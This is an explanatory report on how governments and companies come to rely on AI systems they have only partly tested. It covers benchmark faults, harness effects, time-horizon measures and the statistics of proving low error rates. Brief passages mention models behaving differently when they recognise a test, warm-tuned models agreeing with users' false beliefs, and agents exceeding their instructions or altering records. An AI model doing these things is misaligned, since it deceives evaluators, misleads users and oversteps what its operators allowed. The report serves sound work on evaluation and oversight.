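# Relying on AI systems whose capabilities are only partly known: government, critical infrastructure and company decisions

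## What it means to rely on a partly known AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now sort applications, draft official letters, pick out suspicious contracts and recommend or make decisions in government offices, utilities and companies. The organisations that use them have test results on certain tasks under certain conditions, and perhaps a few months of experience, but beyond that they mostly have to guess how the systems will perform. Such systems are partly characterised. This is true of nearly every system that runs on a modern language model, because the model accepts any text as input and nobody can test every possible input.

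An organisation relies on an AI system when it arranges work so that the result depends on the system performing as expected. A caseworker who asks a chatbot to tidy a letter and reads the result before sending it does not rely on the chatbot in this sense, because she would lose only ten minutes if it became unavailable. Her office does rely on it if it has halved the writing team because the chatbot drafts faster. Reliance differs from trust, which is a belief about the system, and either can exist without the other. A clerk who doubts a computer's ranking of files but has time to read only the top twenty still relies on the ranking.

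Use can turn into reliance without anyone deciding that it should. Schools Week's *DfE plans to use AI to help answer your emails* describes a tool at England's Department for Education that drafts replies to outside correspondence. Officials expected it to cut drafting time from 30 minutes to one minute, and eventually to cover 80% of the department's monthly queries. They also expected staff to spend the saved time on more complex work. Once staff have done so, the department can return to drafting by hand only by taking people off other work.

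Three hypothetical examples show how the consequences of an AI system's mistakes can vary. A benefits office receives more claims each morning than its caseworkers can read, so a system sorts them into those to pay quickly, handle normally or examine closely. Another system advises a grid operator's control room on which circuit breakers to open or close, and in what order, to route power around a fault or make a line safe for a repair crew. A third sets the prices of several thousand products for an online retailer several times a day. The retailer can usually correct a wrong price by the afternoon. A claim in the wrong pile may leave a family without income for weeks, and nobody may connect the delay with the sorting. Bad switching advice, if the control room follows it, could black out a district or put current through a line that someone is repairing.

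### The model and the system around it

The benefits office could have bought either of two different products. One is a predictive model for a single task. Its developers train it on, say, five years of past claims, and it produces one number for each new claim, the estimated chance that the claim contains an error. They can hold back some of the past claims from training, run the model on them and count its mistakes. Everyone knows what this test measured, though the result may no longer hold when the benefit rules change or different people start to apply.

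The other product is a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, which its developer trains for many tasks rather than specifically to sort benefit claims. The office would usually rent it from a provider, the company that develops or serves the model. The office writes instructions in ordinary English, sends the text of the claim and gets an answer back. It doesn't need years of labelled records, the model can read the rambling covering letter that a predictive model would ignore, and the same subscription will draft the reply. However, the office loses the natural list of things to test that it would have with a predictive model.

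People who advise on such projects already worry about that loss. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, wrote that the panel, which advises the UK's Government Digital Service, had seen how hard it is to evaluate language models' output. This is hard even when the system bases its answers on authoritative documents it has looked up, and harder when a public body has no collection of past queries with good answers to compare against. She added that a warning not to rely on the answers might arguably be enough for a private company, but that wrong advice from a public body can harm the people who follow it.

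Governments use both kinds of product. The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), a survey of mostly rich countries, found that older forms of machine learning remain more common than generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Still, 64% of member countries used generative systems for at least one purpose, often through commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. UK departments have a mixture of in-house and commercial systems, according to a minister's parliamentary answer of May 2025, republished on Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* page (2025).

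A model that an office rents is always one layer of a served system, and it is the whole system that answers requests. The provider and the office both write instructions for the model. Filters block some requests and some answers, and tools might let the model search a claims database or run a calculation. Routing determines which of several models handles a request, and hosting covers the computers and settings on which everything runs. Changing any of these layers can change the answer to the same claim.

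The software around a model can greatly affect its performance. *Anatomy of an AI system*, an essay in the newsletter On Energy, compares scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of whether models can solve software engineering problems. Six leading models running inside the same software scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% there and 55.4% inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. The change of software raised its score by 9.5 points, about twice the 4.9-point gap between the best and worst of the six models. This is one coding test, and the ratio could be quite different for benefit claims or switching advice. Still, a buyer who knows only the model's name does not know which system it has bought.

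### Four things the organisation does not know

The office's knowledge of the system has four gaps, and it helps to consider them separately because closing one often doesn't close the others.

An organisation that relies on a partly known AI system does not fully know what the system can do. The system may be unable to do something expected of it, such as read a scanned form. It may also be able to do more than anyone planned for, which matters once it has tools. A grid operator may install software to recommend switching steps and later discover that the software could also reach the controls. Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, told Parliament in October that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) behave unexpectedly or go beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was also considering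 how a cyber security bill could better protect essential services.

The office also doesn't know exactly where the system fails. Average accuracy can look acceptable even when the errors fall mostly on particular people. The UK's Department for Transport has a tool, running on Google's Gemini models, that sorts replies to public consultations into themes. According to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*, an Alan Turing Institute report found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups when it matched replies to themes. Several language models vote on each match, but the team had assigned its limited reviewers mainly to checking the themes themselves. Staff do look again when they analyse the results and write the report, so they may catch some of the errors. The team did at least measure the problem, which an office that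 looked only at overall accuracy would have missed.

The office also does not know how the system will change, because the provider can alter any layer it controls and does not always tell its customers. Finally, the office cannot be sure that the system will remain available, since a provider may withdraw a model or suffer an outage. If that happens, the work depends on whether the office has a fallback, meaning a tested way to carry on without the AI system.

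Open-weight models show why the separation is useful. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so an organisation can run a copy on its own machines. According to the OECD, governments may prefer these models because they offer more control over data and security, more room to adapt the model to local languages and procedures, and less dependence on a single vendor. The organisation's copy does not change unless the organisation changes it, and no provider can switch it off. This removes much of the uncertainty about change and availability, but it does not show what the model can do or where it goes wrong. In the United States, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese open-weight models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee was making a case against Chinese technology, which readers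 should bear in mind, but the same gap in evaluation exists for models from any country.

### Advising, filtering and acting

How much this matters depends on the system's authority, meaning what it may do without a person's approval. The organisation sets that authority when it designs the work.

An advisory system produces output that a person can accept, change or reject. The education department's drafting tool is advisory because a member of staff must review each draft before sending it. The grid operator's switching system is also advisory, as long as an engineer decides whether to follow its advice. This protection is only as good as the engineer's check, and people tend to check less after seeing a machine get things right all week.

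A filtering system determines what a person sees, or sees first. In the House of Commons, an AI feature helps staff find repeated written questions by listing earlier ones that are at least 80% similar to a new question. Staff then decide whether the rules bar the new question. When an MP asked how the House authorities had assessed the feature's accuracy, the reply, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), was that staff found it helpful. The reply included no error rate, but it did mention that staff still use the older search tools. This is a safeguard because it gives them another way to find duplicates that the feature misses.

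Mistakes in filtering are harder to see, so it would be misleading to call filtering weak only because a person still makes every decision.

Brazil's Alice system scans public purchases for signs of fraud, error and waste. The OECD reports that in 2023 it analysed nearly 191,000 purchases and prompted 203 audits, about one for every 940 purchases, and that the time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8. No team of auditors could have read all those files, which is a strong argument for the system. However, while auditors discover false alarms when they investigate the purchases Alice flags, they discover missed fraud only if someone checks the purchases it did not flag. The benefits office has the same problem with the claims in its quick-payment pile.

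A system that acts carries out the decision itself. The retailer's pricing system does this, and a mistake reaches customers before any employee knows of it. Iceland's government chatbot, Askur, is a milder example. It answers members of the public directly and, according to the OECD, handles 90% of citizen correspondence. Its work resembles that of the English education department's drafting tool, but the main difference is that no official checks Askur's answers before the public reads them. *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out a plan to use AI agents in national services, starting with an optional assistant for job seekers that Anthropic would help to build.

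### How far adoption has gone

In the OECD's survey, 35 of 36 member countries used AI in at least one area of government. The share using it for internal processes rose from 70% in 2023 to 86% in 2025, and for public services from 67% to 75%. Only 36% used it in policymaking. Germany and the United States did not take part. A country counts as a user if it has a single application, so these figures show how widely AI has spread but very little about how much governments depend on it. Fourteen of the 36 countries require a risk assessment before deployment, and 11 carry out audits afterwards.

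The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% of the UK government bodies that answered a survey had deployed AI, and another 37% were piloting or planning it.

Individual staff have moved quickly too. The Civil Service People Survey for 2025 drew responses from 343,961 UK officials in 102 bodies. Head Topics' *Whitehall AI Survey Reveals Civil Servant Usage Amid Speechwriter Controversy* reports that 27% thought AI tools saved them an hour or more a week. The share was 57% in the science and technology department and 50% in the Treasury. These are people's own impressions, which can be wrong. When the business and trade department studied an AI tool called Redbox, some tasks, such as producing research, went faster, but others, such as analysing data, took longer. The 27% also leaves out people who use AI but save less than an hour a week,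 and the question doesn't distinguish officials who wouldn't mind losing the tool from those whose teams have reorganised around it.

### The UK has no central count

The UK has no complete list of the AI systems its government runs, which would be the natural starting point for learning how much it relies on AI. In January 2026, Ian Murray, then a minister at DSIT, was asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. He answered on 24 February that there is "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool" (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026).

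The UK has the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), under which public bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools. One such record, DSIT's *Parlex*, describes a tool that helps civil servants search and understand parliamentary proceedings. The standard is compulsory for government departments, and for other public bodies that provide frontline services or deal directly with the public. But Murray explained in another answer on Parallel Parliament that it concerns tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. An assistant that officials use for internal drafting could therefore fall outside it.

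The standard is enforced through the budget. A team that asks for money for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before the money arrives. This is a sensible approach for new projects, but it seems likely to miss an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already pays for, because nobody has to ask for new money. Spending records cannot fill the gap either. In October 2026 the Science and Technology Committee's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reported that the government had admitted its financial systems do not allow it to publish yearly figures for digital spending by departments and public bodies.

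Individual government departments know more about some aspects of their AI use than others. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. On a narrower point, Lilian Greenwood stated outright in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) that the department, which pays state benefits, does not use open-weight models from developers in China.

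The OECD ranks the UK among the consistently high performers on its measure of AI maturity in government, and only 6 of 36 member countries have an open register of algorithms. The House Homeland Security Committee found a similar situation among American companies, with Chinese open-weight models already widely used across the economy and much of that use hard to track.

Leaving the knowledge with departments is defensible because they understand their own tools and a central list would need constant upkeep. But the work and pensions department took eight days to answer one question about one class of model. If a widely rented model suddenly failed, central officials could consult the published ATRS records, but they would have to ask each department in turn about everything else.

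## What tests before deployment leave unknown

When the benefits office compares general-purpose models, it will probably see benchmark scores first. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers, and developers usually publish results on several when they release a model. The scores help narrow the choice, but the office wants to know how often its own system would put a claim in the wrong pile, which no public benchmark measures. To estimate that error rate from a published score, the office has to assume that the test questions were sound, that its software resembles the testers' software, and that benefit claims resemble the test's tasks.

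### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published in August 2024. For each problem, a model has to fix a real fault in open-source software, and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 candidate problems after three experts had reviewed each one.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In over a third of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description didn't. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned,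 so a correct fix without a function of that name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI picked those 138 because a model kept failing them. It did not audit the other 362, where a lenient test could have passed a wrong fix.

Faults like these lower scores, but seeing the problems in training raises them. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that models had seen some of them in training. For certain tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem text. A buyer therefore can't correct a score of 80%, because nobody knows how much the leaked answers added.

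OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It later audited the test's 731 public tasks and found that about 30% were flawed, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*. A comparison between two models can still be valid, since both face the same flawed tasks, unless one has seen more of the answers. The benefits office can use such a comparison to choose a model, but it can't use the score to estimate how many claims the model would get wrong.

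### The same model with two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs tests of general reasoning, published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try things, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. People can solve all of the games.

A model needs software, often called a harness, to show it the state of the game and carry out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories, so the model can build on earlier work. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with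 the Provider Adapter.

Those two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the software alone made a difference of almost 36 points. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its own provider's tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison that mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Two months earlier,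 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown how much the software mattered for Sol. Part of the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra therefore came from the change of harness.

The effect isn't always this large. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, moved its tests to new software in January 2026 and ran five models in both the old and new versions. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that two of the five did significantly better in the old software, but the overall estimates stayed within the previous margins of error. So buyers have no standard correction to apply. A model might do much better in the benefits office's software than its published score suggests, or much worse if the office's supplier has left out the features that produced the score.

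### How long a task can a model complete?

Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which is hard to relate to a job. METR tries to address this with a time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which a model should succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works much faster than the expert, so the horizon measures how hard a task it can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

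To calculate a horizon, METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed; for the rest it relies largely on experts' estimates. The model then attempts every task several times. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

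In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was at least 16 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, at least four-fifths shorter.

Even an 80% success rate is far too low for much of the work in this report's examples. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) notes that some tasks need success rates of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, especially where reliability is critical and the output is hard to check. If Mythos's 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the two published figures would determine both h and β, and extrapolating with the formula would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes.

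A 99% horizon would be close to meaningless, because it depends almost entirely on the shape METR assumed for the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) includes a variant in which a model has a half-percent chance of failing any task, however easy. If the rest of the curve stays the same, this change moves the 50% horizon by about 1% but cuts the 99% horizon by more than half. METR's data can't settle which version is right.

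METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon properly, but its whole suite has only 228. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. The audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how hard that standard would be to meet. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace to the ones it can measure, but this does not establish how long they are now.

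METR also distrusts its longest measurements at 50%, and warns on its chart that anything above 16 hours is unreliable. The main reason is that it has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. Once a model passes most of the hardest tasks, few failures remain to show the limits of its ability.

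A few tasks can then change the result a lot. When METR removed the tasks whose texts are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done so well on a few research engineering problems. METR also tried replacing Opus 4.6's real results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it improved the model's record. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which extended it toward longer tasks. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

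Despite these problems, the time horizon still serves its original purpose of tracking progress over years. Horizons have risen from seconds to many hours, so a twofold error hardly changes the trend. But that error matters a great deal to a manager who wants to know whether a model can handle a particular four-hour job.

### Twenty steps in a row

Many jobs go wrong if any one step goes wrong. Suppose the grid operator's advisory system draws up a plan of 20 switching operations and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole plan is right is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%, so nearly one plan in five would contain a mistake. For 99% of plans to be right, the system would have to get about 99.95% of operations right, or roughly one error in 2,000.

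Independence is a big assumption, and it could be wrong in either direction. If all the errors fell in 1% of plans, perhaps those for one unusual substation, and every operation in those plans was wrong, the other 99% of plans would be perfect. If no plan had more than one error, only 80% would be perfect. A test of single operations would show 99% accuracy in both cases, so the operator has to test whole plans to find out where in this range its system falls.

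There is some evidence that errors cluster. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon at the time. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is encouraging for the grid operator if its engineers can tell in advance which tasks the model will fail, since they can do those themselves. If they can't, a plan for the unusual substation will look as convincing as the others.

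### From the test to everyday work

The broadest review of these problems is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Over 100 independent experts helped to produce it, and nominees from more than 30 countries advised. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Its evidence ends before December 2025, and some of its figures are already out of date, such as its estimate of about 25 minutes for the 80% horizon of the best models. But the reasons it gives for the gap don't depend on how capable the models are.

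Some benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. A multiple-choice test may let a model find the right option by a shortcut that wouldn't work on an open question. Even a sound test may miss what happens with real users. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice and agreeing with users' false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. The benefits office might well want its letters to sound warm. Instructing a model to write kindly may do less harm than retraining did in the study, but a benchmark score would be a poor way to check whether the letters had become less accurate.

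Real claims also contain things that test writers tend to leave out. Models get more maths problems wrong when the question includes irrelevant information, and a claimant's covering letter may be mostly irrelevant. In another study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. These were older models, and knowing about daily life differs from sorting claims, but an office that serves people from many countries has reason to check its errors group by group.

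METR's tasks also differ from office work. They are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they come with clear instructions, and a program can usually mark the result. When METR applied its method to other fields, the horizons for visual work on a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This difference would matter to the benefits office if its system had to click through an old claims database rather than receive each claim as text.

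Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to work.

### What an organisation's own trials add

The office could avoid some of these problems by running its own test. It could put 500 of last year's claims through the exact system it plans to use and compare the results with its caseworkers' decisions. The tasks and software would be the right ones, and because claims are confidential, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. OpenAI now argues for privately written tests marked by trained people, despite the expense. Bengio and colleagues note research that recommends testing in real working conditions as well as testing the model alone. The Department for Transport studied its own consultation tool on the department's own task and found that it was less accurate for some groups, which no coding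 benchmark would have revealed.

The trial needs a reliable set of right answers, and Tennison's advisory panel had already seen how hard evaluation is when a public body doesn't have one. Old decisions are an imperfect substitute because caseworkers make mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified still contained about 82 faulty problems after three experts had reviewed each one, so an office with two busy caseworkers should expect some wrong answers in its own set. Whenever the system disagrees with the old decision, someone has to reread the claim and work out which was wrong. They should also reread some of the claims where the two agree, since the system and the caseworker may have made the same mistake. Running each claim several times also helps, because a model can give different answers to the same text.

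The office should measure the trial's results rather than ask staff how it went. In one study that Bengio and colleagues report, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them more productive. They also cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people performed with it. So if caseworkers will see the system's ranking before they decide, the trial has to include caseworkers who see it.

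Even a careful trial of a few hundred claims will probably miss an error that happens once in several thousand, and the results may no longer hold once the provider updates the system. Last year's claims reflect that year's rules and economy, so they may contain nothing like the wave of applications that follows a factory closure. Staff who know about the trial may check more carefully than they will afterwards. The office can also test only for behaviour that somebody thought of. If the system has access to a claims database, a trial that measures sorting accuracy won't show whether the system might also alter a record.

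How much these gaps matter depends on how quickly mistakes come to light and whether the organisation can safely let them happen. The online retailer can try its pricing system on a few hundred products, see most of the bad prices within a day and correct them, so it could learn most of what it needs to know from a trial of a few weeks. The benefits office has to follow claims for months and investigate a sample from every pile, including the claims it paid quickly. The grid operator is in the hardest position. It can replay old faults, use a simulator, or let the system give advice that nobody follows and compare it with what the engineers did. But it can't cause a major fault on a live network to see how the system copes, even though that is when its engineers would most need the advice to be right.

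## How much a record of good performance can prove

After the trial, the benefits office starts using the system to sort claims. Each week, caseworkers check a random sample of the sorted claims, and they may find nothing seriously wrong for months. This record is better evidence than a benchmark score, but it proves less than most people would guess.

### Three divided by the error rate

Call an error serious if it leaves a family without income for weeks, and let p be the share of claims on which the system makes one. The chance that it gets through one claim without a serious error is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets through n claims in a row is (1 − p)^n. To claim that the error rate is below p, the office needs a clean run so long that a system with a rate of p would rarely manage it. The usual meaning of "rarely" is 5% of the time:

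(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the minimum n is about 3/p.

If the office wants to state that fewer than 1 in 10,000 claims has a serious error, it needs to check about 30,000 claims and find none. At 1,000 claims a week and 15 minutes per check, this would take about seven full-time caseworkers 30 weeks.

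Now suppose they find one serious error. The office has to add the chance of exactly one error to the chance of none:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

This gives n of about 4.7/p, or 47,000 claims, so a single error adds 17 weeks to the office's test. The office should decide in advance how many errors to allow. If it extends the test whenever it finds an error, a bad system gets several chances to pass by luck, and the office would need stricter figures than these.

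Good systems often fail this test too. A system that makes 1 serious error in 30,000 claims has a third of the target error rate, but it has only a 37% chance of processing 30,000 claims without an error. To have a 95% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 585,000.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives another way to interpret a clean record. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior view of its reliability, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 30,000 claims without a serious error, the office could be about 97% confident of handling the next 1,000 without one, but would have only an even chance of doing so for another 30,000.

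### When the sample becomes impossible

Thirty weeks of checking is expensive but possible. To show fewer than 1 serious error in a million, the office would need to check 3 million claims, which would take about 58 years.

Engineers met this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail in only one of every billion ten-hour missions. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before it failed. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

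Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves the software less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose 3.7-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

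*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. To show the same for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common, the fleet would need only two months. A record can therefore support claims about common failures long before it can support claims about the rare ones people usually worry about most.

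Showing that a system is slightly better than people is harder still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 11 billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. Suppose caseworkers make serious errors in 1 claim in 1,000 and the office's system makes 20% fewer. By the same formula, the office would have to check about 124,000 claims to detect the difference, even if it already knew the caseworkers' error rate exactly.

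### What the calculation assumes

The 3/p rule treats each claim as a separate trial. But if a factory closes and hundreds of people send in almost identical forms, the system will probably sort them all correctly or all wrongly. If every claim came in a group of ten near-identical ones, the office's 30,000 claims would amount to only 3,000 trials, enough to support the conclusion that the system makes fewer than 1 error in 1,000.

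Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when test results may not be independent, testers need a certain amount of confidence in a system before they start. Without it, good results will eventually make them less confident that the system is reliable enough. This is probably because a mediocre system could also produce a very long run without failures if its test cases all resembled one another. In some of the paper's scenarios, a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a record with none.

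The rule also assumes that the mix of claims stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that tests predict later reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of later use. Suppose the system makes serious errors only on claims from self-employed people, and gets 1 in 200 of those claims wrong. While such claims make up 1% of the total, the overall rate of serious errors is 1 in 20,000, well within the office's target. If a recession raises their share to 10%, the overall rate becomes 1 in 2,000, although the system hasn't changed.

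A clean record also means little unless the checkers can recognise an error. If they notice only half of the serious errors, the office needs 60,000 clean claims rather than 30,000. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that 60% of car crashes and 25% of injuries may go unreported, even though a crash is much easier to notice than a wrongly sorted claim. A year without complaints is therefore weaker evidence than a year of checks that find no serious errors. Checkers can also mistake a correctly sorted claim for an error, and one such false alarm would add 17,000 claims to the test if nobody corrected it.

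Finally, the system has to stay the same. Suppose its provider updates the model in week 20 of the 30. The office then has 20,000 clean claims from a system it no longer uses. If the office restarts its count after each update, and updates arrive more often than every 30 weeks, it will never reach 30,000.

The office can cause the same trouble itself by rewriting the model's instructions after an error. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

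### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor give partial weight to 20,000 checked claims after a small update to the system. Discarding them seems wasteful, but counting them all in full would be rash, because the update may have made the system worse. The assessor states how probable she considers various error rates before the test, then uses Bayes' theorem to revise those probabilities as results come in.

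When failures are rare, an assessor's starting beliefs can determine what she concludes from a test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only 1,000 hours. She essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before she begins testing.

Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to limit how much an assessor has to assume. She states only a few beliefs that she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the error rate is below this level". The method then uses whichever set of starting probabilities fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence in the system.

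*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RAND's example. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, rather than 275 million, to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs 476 million.

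Under the same beliefs, scaled to its own target, the benefits office would need about 7,500 claims without a serious error if its initial confidence is strong and 52,000 if it is weak. But strong confidence here means being 90% sure, before starting, that the system makes fewer than 1 serious error in a million claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car maker could base such confidence on a simple backup that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods, but an office renting a language model has no obvious equivalent.

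Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when a new version replaces one that has already passed. The assessor must then also decide how confident she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. The table shows their results for the car after 69 million clean miles, and what their formula gives for the office after 7,500 clean claims.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles | Further clean claims |
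|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | about 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | about 19,000 |

In the last row, the new version needs more testing than the old one did because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's error rate but believes only that the new version is probably no worse. Because so much depends on that belief, the office needs good grounds for it.

Another formula from Littlewood and Strigini suggests how hard it is to find such grounds. They used it for development methods, but it also works for updates if each update is equally likely to be harmless. If the observer started with no view and all n updates so far have been harmless, the estimated chance that the next one will be harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Three harmless updates give 80%, but it takes 98 to reach 99%. The office would also have to know that the earlier updates were harmless. It could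 raise its confidence faster by comparing the two versions on the same claims.

A related method applies when the cases change but the system does not. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer, with an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, so each winter scenario was worth roughly an eighth of a summer one. Further winter evidence added less and less. The benefits office could use this method when it moves from a busy season to a quieter one, but not when a factory closure makes the claims harder, because it would no longer believe that the new conditions were at least as safe. The method also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and the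 paper leaves combined changes in software and conditions to later work.

An organisation can also expand its use of a system as the record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme in which a company puts cars on the road in stages and, at each stage, calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance that they will run without failure for a limited period ahead. The benefits office might let the system pay 200 claims a week without prior review before allowing 2,000. The office has to be able to tolerate errors in the early stages and notice them before moving to the next stage.

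### Checking the most dangerous claims

The office could also reduce its sample by focusing on the claims where an error would do most harm. Suppose only 5% of claims, those from households with no other income, can lead to a serious error. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to 1 in 500 within that group, so 1,500 clean claims drawn at random from the group would be enough, a twentieth of the original sample.

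The saving depends on the other 95% of claims being harmless, and sampling can't easily establish that. If the office checked 3,000 of them and found no errors, it could show only that their error rate was no higher than 1 in 1,000. Errors at that rate would still be more than nine times the overall target. So the office needs a separate reason to believe these claims are safe, perhaps that the households already receive another benefit. It also has to pick out the risky claims without the system's help. Otherwise, if the system misread a letter and missed that a family has no other income, the same mistake could keep caseworkers from checking the claim.

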